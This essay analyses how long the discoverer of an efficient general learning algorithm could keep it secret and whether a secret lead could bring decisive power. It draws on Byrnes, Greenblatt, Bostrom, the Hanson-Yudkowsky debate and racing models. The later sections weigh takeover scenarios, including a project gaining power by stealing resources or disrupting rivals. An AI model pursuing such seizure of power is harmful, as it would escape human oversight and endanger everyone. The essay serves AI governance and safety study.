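A company also has to attract staff, investors and customers, usually by showing that it has something valuable. Job candidates want to know what they would work on. Investors want a reason to think that the company can beat richer competitors. Customers can measure a product's speed and quality, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer a model's design from its test scores, answers and response times. A sudden price cut may also suggest that a company has found a cheaper method. The company could avoid suspicion by keeping its prices high, but it would then win fewer customers.

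Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, tried to avoid much of this by planning to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that the company discouraged its roughly 20 employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn, and that visiting job candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocks signals.

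The company still needed money, and when it raised $1 billion in September 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that it would approach scaling differently from OpenAI but didn't explain how. In November 2025 Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to make models learn more like people, who need far less data. Sutskever said that he had many opinions and that there was probably a way to do it, but that this was one of the ideas researchers no longer discuss freely. Competitors therefore know roughly what he is looking for and that he thinks it is possible. He also said that the company might release something earlier than planned, which would give competitors more to study.

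### The case for publishing

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought a company's lasting advantage was a team that keeps learning and inventing. In his view, DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and doing so helped it attract researchers, who enjoy seeing others build on their work.

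Outsiders have improved DeepSeek's technology at their own expense. In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, a free program for running language models, published a way to serve DeepSeek's models on 96 Nvidia chips at nearly the speed DeepSeek had reported for its own system. Zhipu later found a much cheaper way to add DeepSeek's sparse attention to an existing model. DeepSeek can use both results, but so can its competitors. It also benefits from what other companies publish, such as Moonshot's work on Muon.

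The evidence that openness attracts talent is mixed. A former DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that being unable to publish can ruin a research career. But SignalFire estimates that Anthropic, which publishes little about how it trains its models, kept more of its new hires than Meta, which was releasing its models' weights at the time. Pay, a company's mission and the chance to work on the best models may matter more to many researchers than publishing.

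DeepSeek also withholds some of its work, including R1's training data. It grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative trading firm of the kind Aschenbrenner admires for keeping secrets, and High-Flyer's money meant it didn't have to rely on sales. In 2024 DeepSeek was still behind the leading American companies, so it had fewer exclusive methods to lose by publishing. Liang's argument is less persuasive for a company that has found a tenfold improvement nobody else knows about.

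## Whether the discoverer of an efficient general learning algorithm could keep it secret

The discoverer of an efficient general learning algorithm could probably keep it secret for between a few months and a few years. A large company that shared the method with fifty employees would keep it secret for closer to a few months. A handful of people who announced nothing could keep it secret for a few years or longer. There is no close precedent, because researchers published nearly all the large advances in machine learning that we know about.

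### The case for a short secret

Machine-learning researchers read the same papers and use the same software, so a discoverer may be only slightly ahead of others. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats AI methods as a family tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010 and the Transformer from 2017. A new kind of general AI would very likely still use neural networks and probably deep learning, so thousands of people would already know much of the technology behind it.

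Shared knowledge produces simultaneous discoveries. DeepSeek and Moonshot announced similar reasoning models on the same day, but both had already seen o1. Without such a demonstration, outsiders took two to seven years to find what GCHQ had found.

If the algorithm is simple, one person could also explain it to another in an afternoon. People disagree about how simple it might be. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of decisions that evolution has optimised. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that only about a megabyte of the genome codes for the brain. At one bit per decision, even the larger estimate would take up only roughly 10 to 100 megabytes, which a thief could copy in seconds. But nobody could explain a design of that size in conversation, and a rival would take far longer to rediscover it.

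A short description may not be enough for a rival to build a working system, as the speedrunning tests with AI agents and the slow work on OpenFold3 showed. Stolen code would help a rival much more than a description would.

A shortage of compute slowed most of the groups that tried to copy GPT-3, but it wouldn't slow groups copying an algorithm that needed little compute. The best example of a breakthrough that needed little compute is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained in 2012 on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week. Most computer-vision researchers were using other methods at the time. AlexNet won that year's main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, and within a year most of the leading entrants had switched to similar networks. Its inventors published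 it straight away, so we can't tell how long they could have kept it secret.

Experiments that use as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime are also becoming affordable. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that a brain does very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, and that this much compute cost about $200,000 then and would cost about $30,000 five years later. A university department could pay for several runs at the lower price.

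Finally, anyone who uses the algorithm publicly shows that it exists. Rivals took much more interest in OpenAI's reasoning work after they could try o1. Word of a discovery can also get out before its owner is ready. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, the first clues to recent mathematical breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic included vague social media posts by employees and claims by researchers who said they had seen the findings. Competitors could learn where to look from those clues, though not what the methods were.

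### The case for a long secret

A small team has few people who could leak the method or take it to a competitor. A founder with a large share of the company is also less likely to leave than an ordinary employee. The team would have to stay small, though, and a company with a valuable discovery usually wants to hire more people to develop it.

Rivals and governments can learn about a frontier training run from chip orders, new buildings and electricity contracts, but a run on a few dozen rented chips looks like any other customer's work. A team that can train this cheaply also has less need to raise money, so it has less reason to reveal its results to investors.

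The search for the algorithm may be much easier to notice than the final training run. OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on work other than final training runs. If a team needed a thousand full-size experiments at $200,000 each, someone would have to provide $200 million. A team that could test its ideas on small models would avoid most of this cost.

If an algorithm lies outside the dominant approach, few other researchers may be close to discovering it. Merton argued that most discoveries are made independently by several people, but his argument depends on many people working on the same problem. Few academics were studying ciphers in the 1970s, and differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16 years. Most AI researchers now work on large language models, and many would have no reason to try an unrelated kind of learning.

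The discoverer also doesn't have to release a product. It could use the algorithm for its own research, or sell software written by the resulting system without disclosing how it was made. Quantitative trading firms make money from secret methods without selling them. Isomorphic Labs withheld IsoDDE from public sale but published its scores, and outsiders matched some of them within five months. Publishing nothing would protect a method better, but the company would give up the publicity.

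### Byrnes's scenario

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which nobody yet understands and which large language models lack. He guessed in 2025 that researchers would probably find something like it within 5 to 25 years. As he describes it, the discovery would be very hard to notice in advance but very easy to copy afterwards.

Until shortly before that point, he expects the work to look like an obscure specialty with a few unimpressive demonstrations. Once a system did something that clearly pointed towards human-level intelligence, he thinks researchers would need at most about 30 person-years of further work to make it better than people at nearly everything, which fifteen people could do in two years. The last stage might take almost no time if one training run took the system from unimpressive to superhuman.

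Byrnes thinks researchers would probably use about ten H100 chips and could train a system from scratch in a couple of weeks. They would need little revenue, and any engineer preparing a product could instead be making the next version much better. He therefore expects the first superhuman system to appear before the researchers have released anything.

The same low costs would make the secret hard to keep, because so many groups could afford to use the method once they knew it. Byrnes also points out that neuroscientists have published around 100,000 papers on the brain, which would help anyone who had learned the main idea work out the rest. In his view, the only way to slow things down deliberately would be for one group to be far ahead, keep its algorithms very secret and use its lead for testing. He thinks this would gain "months, at best, not years".

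Rivals might also know most of the steps that led to the discovery. Byrnes expects progress to come from researchers who experiment with small models and post their papers and code online. If he is right, the discoverer could hide only the last few steps, unless it had worked in private for years.

Byrnes argues that such a powerful algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet, because people sometimes overlook simple and valuable ideas for decades. His examples include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat, which is thickest where players most often hit the ball. The bat also shows how quickly an idea can spread once it gets attention. A few players used it in 2024 without much notice. In March 2025 the New York Yankees hit nine home runs in one game with several players using the bat, and players on other teams were ordering their own within days.

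Byrnes also expects language models to remain ordinary research tools rather than discover the new algorithm themselves. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind agent that found a slightly faster way to train Gemini, gives some reason to doubt that. If AI systems do discover the algorithm, several companies with similar models could find it at about the same time.

### Objections to the scenario

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that a weaker and less efficient version of the new method would come first. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. Developers would probably combine early versions with language models, because training on human text gives useful results sooner.

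If Greenblatt is right, the secret would be harder to keep. The early system would need many chips, more engineers and probably outside investment, and its owner would want to use it. Competitors would have a year or more to notice.

Greenblatt also doubts that a system would be quick to develop just because its central idea is simple. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet developers needed years of research to make them as good as they are. Anyone who obtained such a guide would also need time to build a good system from it, so this objection supports a longer catch-up time, even though his other points suggest a shorter secrecy period.

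Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore consist of, say, 20 separate innovations, and researchers who found a few of them would already have something worth using. A third answered that people who copy a finished machine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. Byrnes replied that a system with only some of the pieces might be no better than existing language models, so outsiders still wouldn't notice.

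Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In that version, a team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a less extreme surprise, in which a sudden jump before AI can fully automate AI research is worth at least two years of ordinary progress. A large company could also make the discovery behind such a jump, and it would have far more insiders than Byrnes's small group.

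These are personal estimates from mid-2025. The two men disagree mainly about what an unfinished version of the algorithm could do, which nobody can test without building one.

### Who is looking for data-efficient learning

The risk of rediscovery depends on how many groups are working on similar ideas. No one seems to have published a full count, but several well-funded companies said publicly in 2025 and 2026 that they wanted to build AI that learns from much less data.

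Flapping Airplanes is the clearest example. NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes* reports that the company announced a $180 million funding round in January 2026, at a $1.5 billion valuation, and is keeping its specific research directions secret. It has still given competitors some hints, and The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* says the company is interested in new loss functions and may replace gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as data-efficient as current models, which fits Patel's comparison of the words people hear with the tokens models train on. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI*, its three founders take ideas from the brain but don't feel bound to copy it.

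Investors seem to find the idea of data-efficient learning attractive. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn calls data efficiency the bottleneck to the next stage of AI, though he works for Sequoia, which invested in Flapping Airplanes. The Decoder reports that a second company, Core Automation, was seeking up to $1 billion for similar research. Its founder, Jerry Tworek, had worked on reasoning models at OpenAI.

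The Biological Computing Co., founded by two neurosurgeons, has raised $25 million. One of the founders says in Fortune's *Two neurosurgeons raised 25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (2026) that the company builds mathematical models of how neurons respond to information. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised far more and disclosed almost nothing about its methods.

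Other groups publish much more. Pathway released the design and code of Dragon Hatchling, a brain-inspired language model, in autumn 2025. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, discussed models that learn from experience in an interview with Lorica (2026), *What Comes After Transformers?*. The Thousand Brains Project, which develops Mountcastle's idea of a uniform cortex, shares its code. Since 2023, academics have run BabyLM, a contest with published results, to train language models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence.

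Ndea, Keen Technologies and Yann LeCun's AMI Labs also want AI to learn more efficiently, which brings the number of organisations named here to nine, not counting BabyLM's entrants. The large AI companies probably have teams working on the problem too, and there may be dozens of university groups. But these groups disagree about what is missing from current methods, and most are probably wrong about it. Only a few might be close to any particular solution.

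The best-funded start-ups tend to disclose the least, while academics and open projects publish ideas that everyone can use. If one of these start-ups found the algorithm, its competitors would already have much of the same background knowledge.

### A simple model of how long the secret lasts

The model below shows how rivals and insiders together affect the secrecy period. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose each of n rivals rediscovers the method at a yearly rate r, and each of m insiders leaks it at a yearly rate q. If all these rates are constant and independent, the total rate is nr + mq, and

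median secrecy period = 0.69 ÷ (nr + mq) years

The chance that the secret survives for t years is e^(−(nr + mq)t). It falls to one half when (nr + mq)t reaches ln 2, or about 0.69.

| | Large company | Small team |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals (n) | 10 | 3 |
| Yearly rediscovery rate per rival (r) | 5% | 5% |
| Insiders (m) | 50 | 5 |
| Yearly leak rate per insider (q) | 1% | 1% |
| Total yearly rate | 1.0 | 0.2 |
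| Median secrecy period | 8 months | 3.5 years |
| Chance of still being secret after two years | 14% | 67% |
| Median lead with a three-month catch-up time | 11 months | 3.7 years |

The estimate of three months to catch up assumes that training is cheap. A rival that rediscovered the method might need less time, because it would already have some version working.

Leaks and rediscovery are equally likely to end the large company's secret, while rediscovery is three times as likely as a leak to end the small team's. Perfect security would therefore raise the median time the small team keeps its secret only from 3.5 years to 4.6.

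On the earlier figures for staff moves, 18% of insiders leave each year and one in five of those joins a competitor, so 3.6% of insiders join a competitor each year. If the method leaks in no other way, a 1% leak rate means that just over a quarter of these people pass it on. If all of them did, the large company's median would fall to between three and four months.

Past failures are a rough guide to the rediscovery rate. If ten groups had each searched for ten years and only one had succeeded, the rate would be one discovery per 100 group-years, or about 1% a year for each group. At that rate, the large company's median would be 14 months and the small team's almost nine years. Nobody has yet found the algorithm despite decades of research on the brain, which is some reason to expect the secret to last longer. But today's groups have far more money and better AI tools than earlier ones,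 so their rate could be much higher.

### What an announcement would do

An announcement ends the secrecy period as defined here, because outsiders learn that the discovery exists. The same formula can then estimate how long it takes someone to work out the method.

The o1 case gives a rough idea of how much an announcement raises r. No rival announced a comparable model in the ten months between the press reports about Q* and the release of o1-preview. If ten rivals each had a rediscovery rate of 5% a year, the chance that none would succeed in those ten months is 66%. At 20% a year, it is 19%. After the release, DeepSeek took 130 days to publish R1. A median wait of that length implies a rate of about 20% a year for each of ten rivals. A fourfold increase in r therefore fits the dates, but so do many other values, and rivals had heard rumours before the release.

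If an announcement did raise each rival's rate from 5% to 20%, someone would learn the large company's method within about three months half the time. The small team's median would fall from 3.5 years to 13 months if it still had only three rivals. It would probably have more, because other groups would stop other work to join the search. With ten rivals, the median would be four months.

An announcement would probably also make leaks more likely, raising q, because rivals would know whom to recruit and foreign governments would know whom to spy on.

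### Why the rates aren't constant or independent

Rivals often get the same help at the same time. If the discoverer needed an idea from a new paper, rivals could read that paper too. A more capable AI model could have the same effect, as may have happened when Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in cryptography. When somebody makes a discovery, that is also evidence that it has recently become easier to make.

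This kind of dependence can make the secrecy period longer or shorter. Suppose the small team's three rivals are equally likely to be all on the wrong track, with a rate of zero, or all close, with a rate of 10% each. The average is still 5%, but the median secrecy period rises from 3.5 years to 4.5, and the chance that the secret lasts ten years rises from 14% to 32%. A discoverer that doesn't know how close its rivals are should therefore consider a very long secret more likely than the simple model suggests.

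Rates that rise over time have the opposite effect, and rates rise as chips get cheaper, AI agents improve and more start-ups join the search. If the small team's total rate started at 0.2 per year and doubled every year, the median time would be about 21 months instead of three and a half years.

A discoverer that also sells AI models could try to slow its rivals by training those models not to help with research that might lead to the same algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI described a similar restriction in their joint statement on cryptography, which said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used systems. But rivals could use other models, and an unexplained refusal might show them what the discoverer was hiding.

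Leaks aren't independent either. One break-in can expose everything 50 people know, and colleagues sometimes leave together, like the three who returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines. Compartmentalization lowers m by reducing the number of people who know the whole method. But a successful discoverer will tend to hire more people, which raises m again, and each new project that uses the algorithm gives more people a reason to know about it.

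The discoverer might not know when its lead had ended. A rival that rediscovered the algorithm would have the same reasons to keep it secret, so each could continue to believe that it alone had the algorithm. OpenAI seems to have made the opposite mistake with o1, believing that rivals had the method too when they did not.

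## Whether a secret lead would last long enough to matter

A secret that lasts between a few months and a few years is long enough for some purposes but not others. A company can profit from a lead of a few months. Whether it could gain lasting power over its rivals depends on how much the algorithm speeds up the company's research. A developer that wants to test its system for dangers needs to know how many months it has before another developer catches up.

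### Commercial advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, points out that inventors can have a brief monopoly even when they publish, because rivals need time to copy an idea. He adds that an inventor can profit from being the first to know that something has become possible, or from owning something the invention makes more valuable, as when a mining company finds a way to reach ore it already owns.

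A secret method is worth more to an AI company that already has data centres and customers. If a company spends $1 billion a year on training and discovers a method that cuts the cost tenfold, six months of exclusive use would save it $450 million. A team of five with a few rented chips would save almost nothing on its own training in that time, and would have to sell something or find a partner to make money from the discovery.

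The leading American companies' models are also roughly six months ahead of the ones anybody can download, and customers still pay for the leading models. Even the shorter estimates of the secrecy period are therefore probably long enough to matter commercially.

### Comparing the lead with the speed of a takeoff

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, a lead he called a decisive strategic advantage. He thought the answer depended on how the usual gap between rival projects compares with the length of the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. As examples of such gaps, he noted that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, and that the United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

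| Takeoff | Length | What a six-month lead would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days | The leader finishes before the next project starts |
| Moderate | Months to years | One project or several could go through it at the same time |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Many projects go through it together |

Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, covers his equation for the speed of a takeoff:

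rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of that effort itself, each improvement adds to the optimisation power behind the next one. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as quickly.

As KatjaGrace (2014) observed in *Superintelligence 7*, most of the improvement before a takeoff begins comes from the rest of the world. Other projects should therefore be improving at about the same speed, so the leader's advantage at that point may be small.

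In Steven Byrnes's scenario, a couple of weeks of training might take a system from unimpressive to superhuman. That is close to a fast takeoff, in which almost any lead would be enough to finish first. Ryan Greenblatt expects weaker versions to come more than a year before the superhuman one. The takeoff would then be moderate, and a lead of six months might not be enough.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

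The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about the same question on their blogs in 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a single project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, which Hanson thought very unlikely.

Hanson began with the case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to build still better tools, but his team never got far ahead of everyone else. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He also listed conditions that keep competitors close together, including information leaks and shared technical standards.

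Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart had depended on outsiders for almost everything. If a group produces 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5%. An AI that did its own research would produce far more of the progress it used, so each improvement would help produce the next.

Yudkowsky then told a story to illustrate how little lead time a project might need. One country gets emulated human researchers running on extremely fast computers a day before anyone else, at 10,000 times human speed. In an hour they do about a year's work and raise their speed to 100,000 times human speed. In the next hour they do ten more years' work. Yudkowsky said he didn't expect this particular future, and that the first emulations would give nobody a special advantage if computers were still too slow to run them quickly.

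Late in the debate, Hanson said that even twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it only about a million times more effective. He thought that was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

The evidence from 2021 to 2026 supports Hanson on leaks and shared standards. Nearly all developers build on the Transformer, and outsiders matched several unexplained results within five months. The evidence also supports him on the number of contributors, since DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and a group outside the large laboratories all produced techniques that others adopted.

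Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson on the importance of single insights. In one reconstruction, the switch to the Transformer accounted for most of the algorithmic progress up to 2023. But Google published the Transformer, so it didn't get a long lead from it. Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated the importance of hardware. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argued that compute usually accounts for about half of progress even in the models most favourable to his view.

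Developers have stayed close together while people in many organisations did most of the research, so none of this tests Yudkowsky's central premise, which is about AI that does most of its own research. Epoch AI expects companies with the best models and the most chips to increasingly use those models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same.

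An efficient general learning algorithm could also make hardware plentiful again, as Yudkowsky's story requires. If the algorithm needed only one gaming card, existing data centres could run huge numbers of copies from the first day, though the discoverer might not own any of those data centres.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose a developer discovers an algorithm that makes research five times faster, and no one else has it for six months. In that time, the developer makes 30 months of ordinary progress. A follower then obtains the original algorithm, starts where the leader started, and works equally fast.

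| Months since discovery | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Gap | Capability gap with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 120 | 90 | 30 | 1.5 |

The follower always reaches a given point six months after the leader, but it remains 30 months of ordinary research progress behind, five times as much as a six-month gap means today. If the follower's own work during the first six months still counted, it would be 24 months of ordinary progress behind and would need 4.8 calendar months to cover them.

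The gap would grow if the leader's research kept accelerating. For example, if the leader started at five times the normal speed and doubled its speed every six months, and the follower repeated the same path six months later, the leader would be ahead by 43 months of normal progress at month 6 and 87 months at month 12.

Diminishing returns would instead shrink the leader's advantage over time. The last column of the table, in arbitrary units, assumes that capability rises with the square root of total research. The follower stays six months behind, but the difference in capability between the two systems shrinks by almost three-quarters between months 6 and 24. Under this assumption, the leader's advantage is greatest in the first months after the follower obtains the method.

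Research may also speed up less than expected. In the model from Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. If the same rule applied to research effort, a fivefold increase would make progress 2.2 times as fast, and six months would yield about 13 months of ordinary progress.

The time experiments take also limits how much an algorithm can speed up research. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments that the algorithm can't shorten, and it lets them do the other half of their work five times faster, they work only 1.7 times as fast overall and make ten months of progress in six months. A method that made training much cheaper would also shorten many of the experiments, but not those that involve people or physical equipment.

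*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) simulates an ordinary agent and a superintelligent one testing hypotheses. When the remaining problems were easy, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast. When 75% of the hypotheses were unproductive, it was 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary agent slowed down; the superintelligent agent took 13 steps, up from 12 in the easy case. A system much faster than ordinary researchers may therefore still take a long time. The simulation is simple, however, and a real system might learn more from each test.

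A follower with more chips can overtake the leader. By Gan's rule, a follower with four times as much compute would work twice as fast as the leader once it had the method. The leader would gain five months of ordinary progress each month and the follower ten, so the follower would close the 30-month gap in six months. With ten times as much compute, it would need less than three months.

This is a serious problem for a small discoverer, because the largest AI companies have far more than ten times its compute. The discoverer could earn money and rent chips while the breakthrough is still secret, but suddenly ordering thousands of chips would attract attention.

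### Decisive power over rivals

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress is fairly gradual. He suggests that a lead of 3 years could be enough if AI made technological progress 10 times faster, or 0.3 years if it made progress 100 times faster. Either lead would equal 30 years of progress at the ordinary pace.

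The six-month lead in the example is worth only two and a half years by that measure. To be 30 years ahead after six months, a developer would have to make research 60 times faster. With a fivefold speed-up, it would need a six-year lead, which is longer than a large company seems likely to keep a breakthrough secret.

Kokotajlo's argument fails if leaks speed up as much as research does. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he expects them not to, because spies during the Industrial Revolution had decades and a whole economy to steal from, whereas an AI company could keep its innovations inside one organisation for a few months or years. The record so far is less favourable to secrecy, since staff often change companies and AI agents are getting much faster at rebuilding a method once somebody has described it.

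A lead in technology also doesn't guarantee the ability to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but even in 1948 it had fewer than 100 of them, and the bombers that would deliver them were slow. It did not use them to force the Soviet Union to submit. Some participants in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion thought it could have if it had been ruthless enough. Others doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived enormous losses in the war against Germany.

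*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a decisive military advantage today would also have to undermine rivals' nuclear retaliation, and that rivals could keep up if the leading country's gains came gradually. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country that expects a rival to gain such an advantage has a reason to attack first. The leading country might therefore need to hide its progress as well as its method.

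A private company would start from a much weaker position. In the same discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a $1 billion budget. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and even a 10,000-fold rise would bring its output to only a modest fraction of the world's. He thought a very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else, but saw little reason to expect this from slower progress. Another participant objected that a project could gain power by stealing resources or disrupting its rivals, without producing more than they did.

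Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, since those months might separate human-level systems from much more capable ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) objects that temporary leads in AI have not lasted. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion, yet it has no durable lead in capability. This is good evidence about ordinary progress, but Aschenbrenner's claim is mostly about a period of rapid self-improvement. A lead of a few months would matter far more if research sped up 60-fold than if it only doubled in speed.

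### Time for safety work

How long a leader can pause for safety testing depends on the follower's compute as well as the gap in capability. In the worked example, a leader that paused when the follower obtained the algorithm would have six months before the follower caught up. If the follower had four times as much compute, the leader would have only three months. The leader's own AI systems could speed up some of the testing, but people would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

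Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much six more months of safety research might reduce the danger from later AI. Each month of research adds 0.086 units of safety knowledge, S, and the danger at any given level of capability is proportional to e^(−S). Six extra months would therefore cut the later danger by about 40%, and a year would cut it by about 64%. These figures leave out any danger during the wait itself. Gan chose the 0.086 rate to match another group's judgement about how much safety checks could reduce the risk, so it is not a measured value.

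When a developer uses its lead may matter as much as how long the lead is. In Gan's illustrative case, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A developer that discovered the algorithm early might lose its lead before its systems became dangerous enough for it to see what needed fixing.

The leading company also has to know that it is ahead. By Greenblatt's account, OpenAI did not know this when it released o1. A company that thinks its rivals have already caught up would see little reason to delay a release for more tests.

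Governments that were ahead have also sped up because they wrongly believed they were in a close race. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the early American project, although by 1942 Germany had given up on building one before the war ended. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful.

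Better information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. In this model, the risk can rise with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and their knowledge of one another's progress. Teams that learn they are level have a strong reason to take chances. Knowing the position helps most when one team is far ahead, because that team can be careful and still expect to win.

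A cautious leader doesn't necessarily lose its advantage to a reckless follower. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competition between states over risky technologies. In the model, when the states are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Gan is less optimistic about one company slowing down alone, because its rivals in the model slow only part of the way and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that bound everyone. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for major powers to agree to a verified slowdown, so that development takes perhaps a decade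 instead of a year. A developer under such an agreement would depend less on a secret lead, but inspectors would have to see enough of its work to know whether it was complying.

### Whether openness makes races more dangerous

Bostrom's paper on openness gives the main safety argument for keeping advanced methods secret. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the competitors, and more of them will be close to the front. If making a system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished, a team that does the work may lose its place in a tight race to one that doesn't. The more teams there are, the more likely at least one will skip the work. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

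Bostrom (2017), in *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, tentatively suggested that the leader might be a couple of years ahead if developers shared little, a few months ahead if they shared a lot, and not ahead at all if they shared everything. The gaps of recent years are mostly closer to a few months, even though the leading companies have become more secretive.

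Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about full openness. In the model, companies race because the first to finish gets a larger prize and because each company bears only part of the risk it creates. If all of them published every finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each company's research would advance everyone's systems, so that company would bear all of the added risk. The three companies would then slow down to the pace they would choose together, and the takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18.

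The two arguments differ mainly in what they assume about sharing. Gan's result holds only if companies publish everything immediately, but Gan accepts that real companies publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish. A company can then still win by moving first while its competitors stay close behind, which is the situation that worries Bostrom. Partial openness could be more dangerous than either full openness or full secrecy.

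Bostrom also gives arguments for openness. Outside researchers can find safety problems a developer has missed, and people probably fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will control the benefits of AI. If competitors expect to share those benefits whoever wins, they have less reason to rush.

He suggests that the best policy may change over time. Methods that researchers publish long before AI becomes dangerous would probably have spread by then even if unpublished, so publishing them has little downside. Developers could stop sharing at the critical stage. But if everyone knows they can stop, a promise of openness does little to reassure people who fear that one group will keep the benefits.

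A developer that discovers an efficient general learning algorithm could keep it secret while publishing its safety methods and letting outsiders examine its plans. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally favours openness about a project's goals and how it is run. A public demonstration of the algorithm might persuade governments to take the risks seriously, but it would also end the secrecy period.
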